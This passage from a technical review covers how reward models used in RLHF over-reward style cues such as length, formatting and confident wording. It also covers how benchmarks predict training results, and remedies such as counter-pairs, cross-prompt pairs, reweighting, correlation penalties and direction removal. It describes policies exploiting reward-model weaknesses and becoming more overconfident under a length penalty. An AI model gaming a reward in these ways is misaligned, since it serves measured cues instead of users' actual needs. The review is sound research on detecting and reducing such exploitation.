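The team then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model compared 16 of Llama's own responses, and the team used DPO to train a copy on the resulting choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies. The table shows some of the results, which date from 2024. The column "Ranking of generators" gives the rank correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 generators and people's ranking.

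| Reward model | Human votes, hard prompts | Ranking of generators | Checkable answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
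| Length only | 59.8% | 0.34 | 46% | not trained |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models (two of them in the table) brought no improvement.

The last row comes from a baseline that judges by length alone. It did better than a 340-billion-parameter reward model on human votes, but worse than guessing on checkable answers. A reward model could thus get a passable score on human votes between responses from many generators by using a style cue alone.

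By contrast, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 generators almost exactly as people did, but it predicted fewer individual votes correctly than the length baseline. Ranking generators accurately was little help in training, where every response came from the same model. Across the nine reward models, how well a model ranked generators had almost no correlation with the Arena score after training.

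Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But with nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and it was the highest of many they calculated.

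Some of the predictive power of human votes may come from style. Adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered their correlations with the human-vote tests but did not change their correlations with the checkable-answer tests. The accompanying paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), also reports a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with those models.

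### When the prompt asks for a style

Style is mostly a distraction in the tests so far, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes it part of what the prompt asks for. For each of 1,097 instances, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each calling for one of the responses. In an instance about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

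Of 24 reward models and judges, Qwen3-235B picked the intended response from the four most often, 49.27% of the time. Zhou and Li prompted this general language model to rank the responses. The best explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and much more consistent. It gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt 57.95% of the time, compared with 16.34% for Qwen3-235B.

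A reward model with fixed style preferences would score exactly 25% on this test, because it would rank the four responses the same way for all four prompts and so be right for only one prompt. The top scores show that reward models adjust their rankings to the request, though far from reliably.

In RMGAP, the user asks for a particular style, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a reward model relies on style when it should be irrelevant. A reward model could follow explicit requests perfectly and still favour bold headings whenever the prompt doesn't mention format. A low score also doesn't prove that a reward model habitually prefers one style, since it might have misread the prompts. Counting how often the same response wins under all four prompts would help to distinguish a habitual preference from misreading.

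The choice of benchmark can also change which reward model looks better. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model based on Llama beat the one based on Qwen3-8B by 84.1% to 78.4%. On pairs in RMGAP, the Qwen-based model led by 70.0% to 68.0%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in RMGAP, and Zhou and Li did not check whether its scores predict training results.

### The policy as a moving generator

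During reinforcement learning, the reward changes the generator that it scores, ideally multiplying each response's relative probability by e^(r/β), as described earlier. Suppose a share s of the starting policy's responses have some cue, the reward pays w points for it, and the cue is unrelated to anything else the reward pays for. The share after training is

s·e^(w/β) / (1 − s + s·e^(w/β)).

If a policy uses the house style (w = 1.39) in 5% of its responses, that share rises to 17% with β at 1, 46% with β at 0.5, and 93% with β at 0.25. If people value the style at only 0.2 points, a correct reward would have raised the share to about 10% with β at 0.25. At that setting, an error of 1.19 points in the reward changes how often the policy uses the style by more than 80 percentage points.

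If a benchmark were built from the starting policy's responses, 5% of them would contain the cue, so overrating it would barely affect the reward model's benchmark score. As the policy trains, the reward model's error on any given response stays the same, but far more of the policy's responses contain the cue.

Best-of-N selection changes a model's output less than reinforcement learning can, because it makes a response at most N times as probable. Best-of-16 raises the share of house-style responses from 5% to 56%, the maximum possible with any reward model. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, β was 0.05, so under the ideal formula a one-point advantage would multiply a response's relative probability by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Real training stops well short of this, but it can still change the policy much more than best-of-16 does. A benchmark may therefore predict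 the results of selection but not those of reinforcement learning.

### Why a shared lineage might help

RewardBench 2 scores predicted much less about reinforcement learning. In the runs described earlier, reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT's lineage raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60, whether they scored 49.8% or 68.5% on the benchmark. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy despite high scores, and other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

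One possible explanation is familiarity. A reward model that starts from the policy's checkpoint has already learned from text like the policy's, which could help it tell good responses from bad ones as the policy changes. Best-of-16 results still correlated with the benchmark even though the same policy wrote the candidates. If unfamiliarity is the problem, it probably matters more for responses the policy learns to write than for those it writes at the start.

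The size of the scores could also matter. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings or the accuracies, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's responses affects the results of training. They repeated the runs of the mismatched reward models with β at 0.0325, and the gap remained. That is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5, so it doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale. Rescaling each reward model's scores to have the same spread on the policy's responses would be a better test.

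### Has a correction removed the bias or moved it?

Benchmarks are also used to check whether a correction for length or another style cue has worked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a fixed set of test responses (the "audit distribution") cannot establish this. After the correction, the policy may improve, shift towards another spurious feature ("bias substitution"), or get worse because the correction removed something useful ("overcorrection"). They prove that these outcomes can look identical on the test set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every response.

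The argument assumes that the policy gives one response to each prompt and that training reaches the ideal optimum described above. It also assumes a fixed list of features, none of which duplicates the others, and each of which can vary while the rest stay the same. A feature counts as spurious if it makes no difference to the average true reward on the test set once the prompt and the other features are known. The correction estimates how much the reward depends on one feature in the test set and subtracts that amount.

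The proof constructs an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters for the true reward, at w points per standard deviation. The learned reward also pays a points per standard deviation of length and some amount for confidence. The correction removes the payment for length. In the starting policy's responses, length has a correlation of ρ_conf with confidence and ρ_acc with accuracy. If the features follow bell curves, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

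change in confidence = −ρ_conf × a / β
change in true reward = −ρ_acc × a × w / β.

With a, w and β all equal to 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Length and confidence (ρ_conf) | Length and accuracy (ρ_acc) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success, but with more confidence |
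| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases, which also have the same test responses, original and corrected rewards, and true reward. Any score calculated from those responses and rewards must therefore be the same, and the outcome depends only on the starting policy.

Neither formula includes the effect of confidence on the reward. In the third row, confidence rises because this policy's shorter responses tend to be more confident, and it would rise even if confidence had no effect on the reward. "Substitution" in the theorem therefore includes ordinary side effects of shorter responses as well as cases where the policy finds a new way to earn reward.

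### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the effect in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right (the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Sycophancy did not change significantly.

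Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the harm, but the comparison doesn't show how. The reward model may have been rewarding confidence, which became an easier way to earn reward once length was penalized. Alternatively, a model trained to be brief may drop its caveats and the reasoning that helped it find the answer. Training on the length penalty alone would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the second is right, the same harm should appear without any reward model.

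The team also retested published length corrections with best-of-N selection. One correction fits a curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts it from the reward. When the team pooled all the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter responses. On school maths problems, one reward model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

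### The proposed remedy and its limits

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction to a reward model on the responses that the corrected model leads a policy to produce. Researchers would use the reward model before and after correction for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement-learning run, with at least two starting policies from different lineages. They would then compare the quality of the resulting responses and report any change in length, confidence, sycophancy and the overall size of the scores. None of the 30 published corrections that the team surveyed came with all the evidence needed to confirm success. Twelve reported better results from a policy but did not track the other features.

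By a second theorem, such measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This result is limited because the theorem assumes that the changes in true reward and in each spurious feature are known, and those changes define the outcomes. In open-ended chat, estimating the true reward would still require human votes. The method can also detect substitution only among the features that researchers chose to measure.

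The impossibility result is also limited, because it proves that four starting policies with different outcomes can exist, not that real policies often differ this much. It is compatible with the 0.87 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, which comes from comparing many reward models on one policy's responses. A bad score is still informative, because if a corrected reward model still prefers padded answers on the test set, the correction has failed there.

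The result also leaves open the possibility of predicting the outcome from a test set of the starting policy's own responses. In the three-feature example, researchers could measure both correlations on those responses and calculate what the correction would do. More generally, they could sample many responses to each prompt and weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. This works best when β is large. With β at 0.25, a response that scores two points higher than another gets about 3,000 times the weight, so a handful of responses would determine the estimate.

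## What makes reward models rely less on style?

Developers can make a reward model less dependent on style by changing its preference data or training loss, or by correcting its scores after training. Representation Anchoring and retraining on new generators' responses, both described earlier, may also help with style, but they are meant to improve transfer in general. The remedies below are meant specifically to reduce reliance on style cues. None of the studies behind them trained a reward model on some generators and tested it on others, so the evidence on unseen generators is indirect.

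### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

The most direct change to the data is to add pairs in which only the rejected response has the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested in reward models trained on Skywork data. For each feature, they looked for training pairs in which neither response had it. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

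In the house-style example, the style weight was 1.39 because the chosen response had the style in 80 of every 100 pairs. Suppose a developer adds k pairs to each 100 in which the rejected response has the style, and the chosen response still has the better content in 75% of the added pairs. The style weight falls to ln(80/(20 + k)), while the content weight stays at 1.10.

| Added pairs per 100 original pairs | Style weight |
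|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.41 |

Adding 60 pairs removes the reward model's preference for the style, and adding 100 turns it into a penalty. If people value the style at 0.2 points, the right number of pairs is about 45. The training loss doesn't show when to stop adding pairs, so the developer needs human votes on the style itself.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had human votes for their test pairs. The average gap between the reward models' and people's preference for a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their average score on RewardBench hardly changed.

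The improvement came mostly from vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The paper attributes these increases to overcorrection. The reward models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so penalizing these features moved the models away from people's preferences.

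GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognise the way GPT-4o adds jargon, which might not help with another generator's jargon. The tests covered only these five known cues and RewardBench.

### Pairing responses across prompts

A list of five cues leaves out most of the recurring patterns in a generator's responses, such as an opening phrase it often uses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) needs no list because it pairs responses across prompts. For example, a well-formatted answer about changing a car wheel is still a bad answer to a question about South Africa's president.

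For each prompt, they take its own two responses and four more from two randomly drawn prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, which they label as follows:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- Either of the prompt's own responses beats any response to another prompt (eight pairs).
- Two responses to other prompts tie (six pairs).

In the eight pairs with one off-topic response, any style cue is as common among the winners as among the losers, because the prompt's chosen and rejected responses each win four times and the losing off-topic responses are also half chosen and half rejected ones. In the house-style example, when only one response in a pair has the style, that response wins in 80% of the original pairs, but in 56% once the eight new pairs are included.

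The reward model can still use style despite this balance. It can learn to check whether a response is on topic, which is enough to judge all eight pairs correctly, and still use headings to choose between two on-topic responses. The ties discourage this because preferring the off-topic response with headings raises the loss. In a linear reward with a separate feature for being on topic, adding the six ties would lower the style weight from 1.39 to about 0.19.

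The ties made little difference. A policy trained with DPO on the new reward model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% without the ties. Filtering may partly explain this. From a random half of the added pairs, Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only those that an ordinary reward model had misjudged by at least 20 percentage points, so the remaining off-topic pairs were ones it had misjudged because of something other than topic. Adding the filtered pairs increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

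One reward model reads both responses together and gives the probability that one is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 80.6% for the same model trained in the ordinary way. The largest gain was on hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The paper suggests that style cues affect maths and coding less, which could explain the lack of a gain there but not a loss of four points. The ties might explain the loss. Two off-topic responses count as equal even if only one contains an arithmetic mistake, which is a mistake whatever the prompt was. The method treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as spurious, including some that matter.

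The team also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then retrained both reward models. They put the same phrase in front of a random share of new responses and used each model for best-of-N selection. The model trained with cross-prompt pairs picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a cue that nobody has listed in advance, at least when the cue is a fixed phrase unrelated to the prompt. It would be less effective against a cue whose meaning depends on the subject, such as headings that mark good answers in maths and bad ones in coding.

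Much of the improvement in trained policies may have come from correcting for length alone. The adjusted win rate after DPO was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 48.3% with ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, by separating it from quality. ODIN's gain was thus nearly four-fifths of the gain with cross-prompt pairs.

Gemma-2-9B wrote the responses for these policy tests. It is newer than the public datasets in the training mixture, so it was probably an unseen generator. With 64 responses to choose from, the adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% with the ordinary reward model to 62.8% with the new one. The method seems to help on at least one unseen generator, but the study didn't compare this gain with the gain on a known generator, and a language model judged the results.

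### Giving less weight to pairs won on style

A developer can also keep the data unchanged and reduce the influence of pairs that teach the reward model to rely on style. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by testing the model on altered responses while it trains. Before training starts, fixed rules produce versions of each chosen response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. These versions are meant to keep the same content, and for maths and code they must keep details such as the numbers.

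At each training step, the current reward model scores the original chosen response, its altered versions and the rejected response. For each altered version, the method records the change in the score difference, Δ, and whether the rejected response now wins, F (1 if so, 0 if not). The sensitivity of the pair and its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss are

s = average Δ + μ × average F
weight = max(0.1, 1 − γs),

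where μ sets the extra penalty for a change of winner. The experiments used γ = 1.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. If removing the bold headings lowers the chosen response's score to 1.6, Δ is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If removing them lowers it to 0.8, Δ is 1.2 and the rejected response now scores higher, so the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

In the house-style example, removing the style from a chosen response changes its score by w_s. The 80 pairs with the style on the chosen response therefore count for 1 − w_s each, while the other 20 keep their full weight because there is nothing to remove. Leaving out the penalty for a change of winner, the style weight settles where

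w_s = ln(80 × (1 − w_s) / 20),

which gives about 0.56. This is well below the content weight of 1.10, so content now decides every pair in which the two conflict. Unlike added pairs, this method cannot turn the preference into a penalty here, because the discount disappears as w_s approaches zero. But it also leaves some of the unwanted preference in place.

The weights have to be recalculated as the reward model changes during training. Ordinary training gave an overall accuracy of 69.0% on RM-Bench. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised this to 73.1%, but calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned which cues to reward, so its sensitivity scores pick out the wrong pairs.

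RM-Bench also tests reliance on style directly. In its Easy comparisons, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons, the worse answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The table includes published results for other reward models trained on different data, so only the two Qwen3 comparisons isolate the effect of a method.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
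|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 36.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |

DynaCF narrowed the gap by 8.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one, but the smaller model only improved from worse than chance to chance. Switching to the larger base model alone helped about as much.

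The gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On RewardBench 2, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.5% to 66.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 67.9% to 68.0%. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested the method only on benchmarks. They also altered only the chosen responses, so a pair whose rejected response has the style keeps its full weight, however strongly the style affects that response's score.

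### Penalising correlation with listed cues

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add terms for several cues to the loss at once. They call their method Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation. It measures features f₁, f₂ and so on for every response, including length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss is

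loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ × Σⱼ corr(r, fⱼ)².

K is a weighted average, over the features, of exp(−(difference in fⱼ)² / ωⱼ²), where ωⱼ sets how quickly the value falls as the difference grows. It equals 1 when the two responses match on every feature and is close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting K means that a pair needs a wider score gap when the listed features can't explain the choice, so that pair has a stronger effect on training. The last term penalises any correlation between reward and a listed feature across a batch of responses.

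The subtraction has little effect at the strengths used in training, where λ₁ never exceeded 0.1. For a pair with a score difference of 1.0, the largest possible K raises the gradient from 0.27 to 0.29. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

On RewardBench, a Llama-3-8B reward model trained this way scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training and 87.0% for an earlier method by Yang and colleagues (2024). Yang and colleagues' method regularises the hidden representation by training the network to keep generating text while it learns to score, so that preference training doesn't erase what the network had already learned.

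The evidence on style is mixed. Ye and colleagues report that their model's rewards on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. Yet their model got 90.6% of the Easy comparisons right and 46.9% of the Hard ones. This gap of 43.7 points is wider than that of the public Skywork model in the table above. A version of Yang and colleagues' method had a smaller gap, 34.9 points, but mainly because it did worse on the Easy comparisons.

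A near-zero correlation can coexist with a wide gap for at least two reasons. The penalty doesn't directly address Markdown formatting, which isn't one of the listed features. It also pools responses to different prompts. As with the length correction described earlier, a near-zero correlation across all prompts doesn't rule out a length preference among responses to the same prompt, which the Hard comparisons would reveal.

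The features also oddly include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, so the loss discourages the reward from following those ratings, even though people choose responses largely for their helpfulness. The penalty is weak enough that accuracy still rose, but a stronger one could do harm.

Ye and colleagues tested their reward model with policies as well as on benchmarks, using responses from Gemma-2-9B. It led to higher win rates than ordinary training, ODIN or cross-prompt pairs did. Gemma 2 was probably new to this reward model too, since the reward model's training data came from the same collection that Liu, Xiong and colleagues used. But Ye and colleagues also made no comparison with a generator whose responses were in the training data.

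### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct an explicit reward model without retraining it. They look for a direction in its hidden representation that corresponds to a cue, then remove that direction before the scoring layer computes the reward.

To find the direction for length, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school maths problems and then rewrite correct solutions to make them more verbose. The average length rose from 171 words to 477. With h as the hidden representation at the end of a response, the direction is

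p = (average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions), scaled to length 1.

The corrected representation is

h_new = h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far the response lies along the direction and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing remains along p. To remove several cues, the team first adjusts their directions to be at right angles to one another, then subtracts each in turn.

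Since the scoring layer computes r = w·h, the correction changes the reward to

r_new = r − α(p·h)(w·p).

The factor w·p is the number of points the scoring layer gives per unit of verbosity. If p·h is 3 and w·p is 0.5, the correction subtracts 1.5 points. If w·p is −0.5, because the model penalises long answers, the correction adds 1.5 points. The same formula can therefore correct a bias in either direction, and the developer doesn't need to know which.

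Removing p also affects anything else the network represents along it. If verbose solutions tend to explain each step, p will partly represent explanation, and the corrected model will reward explanation less.

### Newer models penalise correct but long answers

Fein and colleagues found both kinds of length bias, and the correction works on both. They measured how often five reward models scored a correct maths solution, in either a concise or a verbose version, above an incorrect one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

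| Reward model | Concise, before → after | Verbose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The 2023 DeBERTa model appears to do well on verbose solutions because it rewarded their length. Once the correction removed this preference, the model did no better than guessing, since it could never tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

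The four newer models have the opposite fault. Allen's model was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, often preferring a shorter wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to discourage long responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people also tend to vote against padding, so a small penalty may be justified, but it shouldn't be large enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

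The correction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and about a quarter of it in the Llama-based Skywork model. It barely changed their accuracy on concise solutions.

### Does the correction work on other responses?

Fein and colleagues applied the same maths-based direction to RewardBench 2, whose responses come from many language models. The correlation between reward and length in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is one of the more relevant results for unseen generators because the team had built the correction from one generator's text. However, it concerns length, which means the same thing in any generator's responses, whereas a stock phrase or a tone may mean different things in different generators' responses.

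In the four newer models, the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in Allen's model. This is expected when a correction gives points back to long answers, but anyone judging by this correlation alone would conclude that the length bias had got worse.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correction. The paper describes the corrected models as not significantly worse, but its test accepted any loss under 5 points. Most of the average loss came from the DeBERTa model, which was already scoring near chance, and Allen's model, which lost 1.9 points.

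The team also tried best-of-N selection, with 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, perhaps because ordinary responses to the same question differ in length far less than the concise and verbose solutions in the earlier test did.

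For chat prompts, the team built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. A judge slightly preferred the responses picked by four of the five corrected models to those picked by the original models, with length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. Allen's corrected model did worse, at 46.2%. The correction may have removed something useful from this model, because the longest and shortest natural responses to a prompt probably differ in content as well as length.

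This direction and the one for the maths selection test both came from Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, so neither experiment shows how a correction transfers to a new generator. Removing a direction did better on average than the published length correction that fits a curve to reward and length. That correction averaged 61.2% accuracy on the maths problems.

### Can one direction capture a generator's style?

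Fein and colleagues divide biases into those that a simple linear correction can mostly remove, such as length, and those it cannot. They put sensitivity to a particular language model's style in the second group, along with sycophancy. They think such a style is too entangled with content and too dependent on the prompt for one global correction to work.

The correction failed for sycophancy. It made some reward models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to agree with a right one. For model style, the paper doesn't report how removing a direction affects the reward. It instead tests how well a linear classifier can detect each property in the hidden representation before and after one direction is removed.

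| Property | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedged wording | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The "before" figures support their view to some extent. A linear classifier detects style less well than length, so more of the style may be in a form that no linear correction can remove. The "after" figures are evidence against their view, since removing one direction left little style that a linear classifier could detect, about as little as for length. Whether a linear correction would reduce a reward model's preference for a familiar style is still an open question.

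One direction may also be too few simply because the average representations of 24 generators can differ along as many as 23. Removing all 23 would also remove whatever information the reward model had about which generators write better answers, and an unseen generator could still differ along another direction. Methods that need no list of styles, such as pairing responses across prompts, seem more promising for unseen generators.

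### When a cue also carries information

Removing a cue improves a reward model only if the cue is a poor predictor of preference among the responses the model will score. In the house-style example, take the new pairs in which only one response has the style, and suppose that response is preferred in a share q of them, still independently of content. The best style weight is again the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)).

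| Share of new pairs in which the style marks the preferred response (q) | Best style weight |
|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

If q is 60%, the right weight is 0.41, rather than the original 1.39 or zero. This weight makes the reward model's predicted probabilities accurate. It is too small to outweigh better content, but it can still decide between two responses whose content is equally good.

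Fein and colleagues' experiments on stated confidence also suggest that partial removal can be better. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model prefers high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The table shows the correlation between the preferred confidence and whether the reward model got the question right.

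| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Fully removing the preference for confident wording worked best for the Qwen-based model. In the two Llama-based models, that preference reflected information the models encoded about the answer, so fully removing it also removed useful information.

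Hedged wording gives a similar result. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and fully removing the corresponding direction eliminated this loss. But on one set of maths questions that the Llama-based Skywork model could answer, the removal also reduced how often it scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, from 100% to 60% of cases. A user who wants a clear answer would probably prefer the direct version in nearly all of these cases.

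The best strength for a correction therefore depends on the responses the reward model will score, and a developer can estimate it from a small sample of them. If people compare 100 pairs of responses from a new generator, where only one response in each pair has the house style, and choose that response 60 times, the estimated weight is 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.20. That would be enough to rule out the original weight of 1.39, but barely enough to distinguish a mild preference from none. The sample would also need pairs with similar content, or a separate measure of content, because style and content are seldom independent in real responses. Even a well-chosen correction could lead to the bias substitution described earlier.
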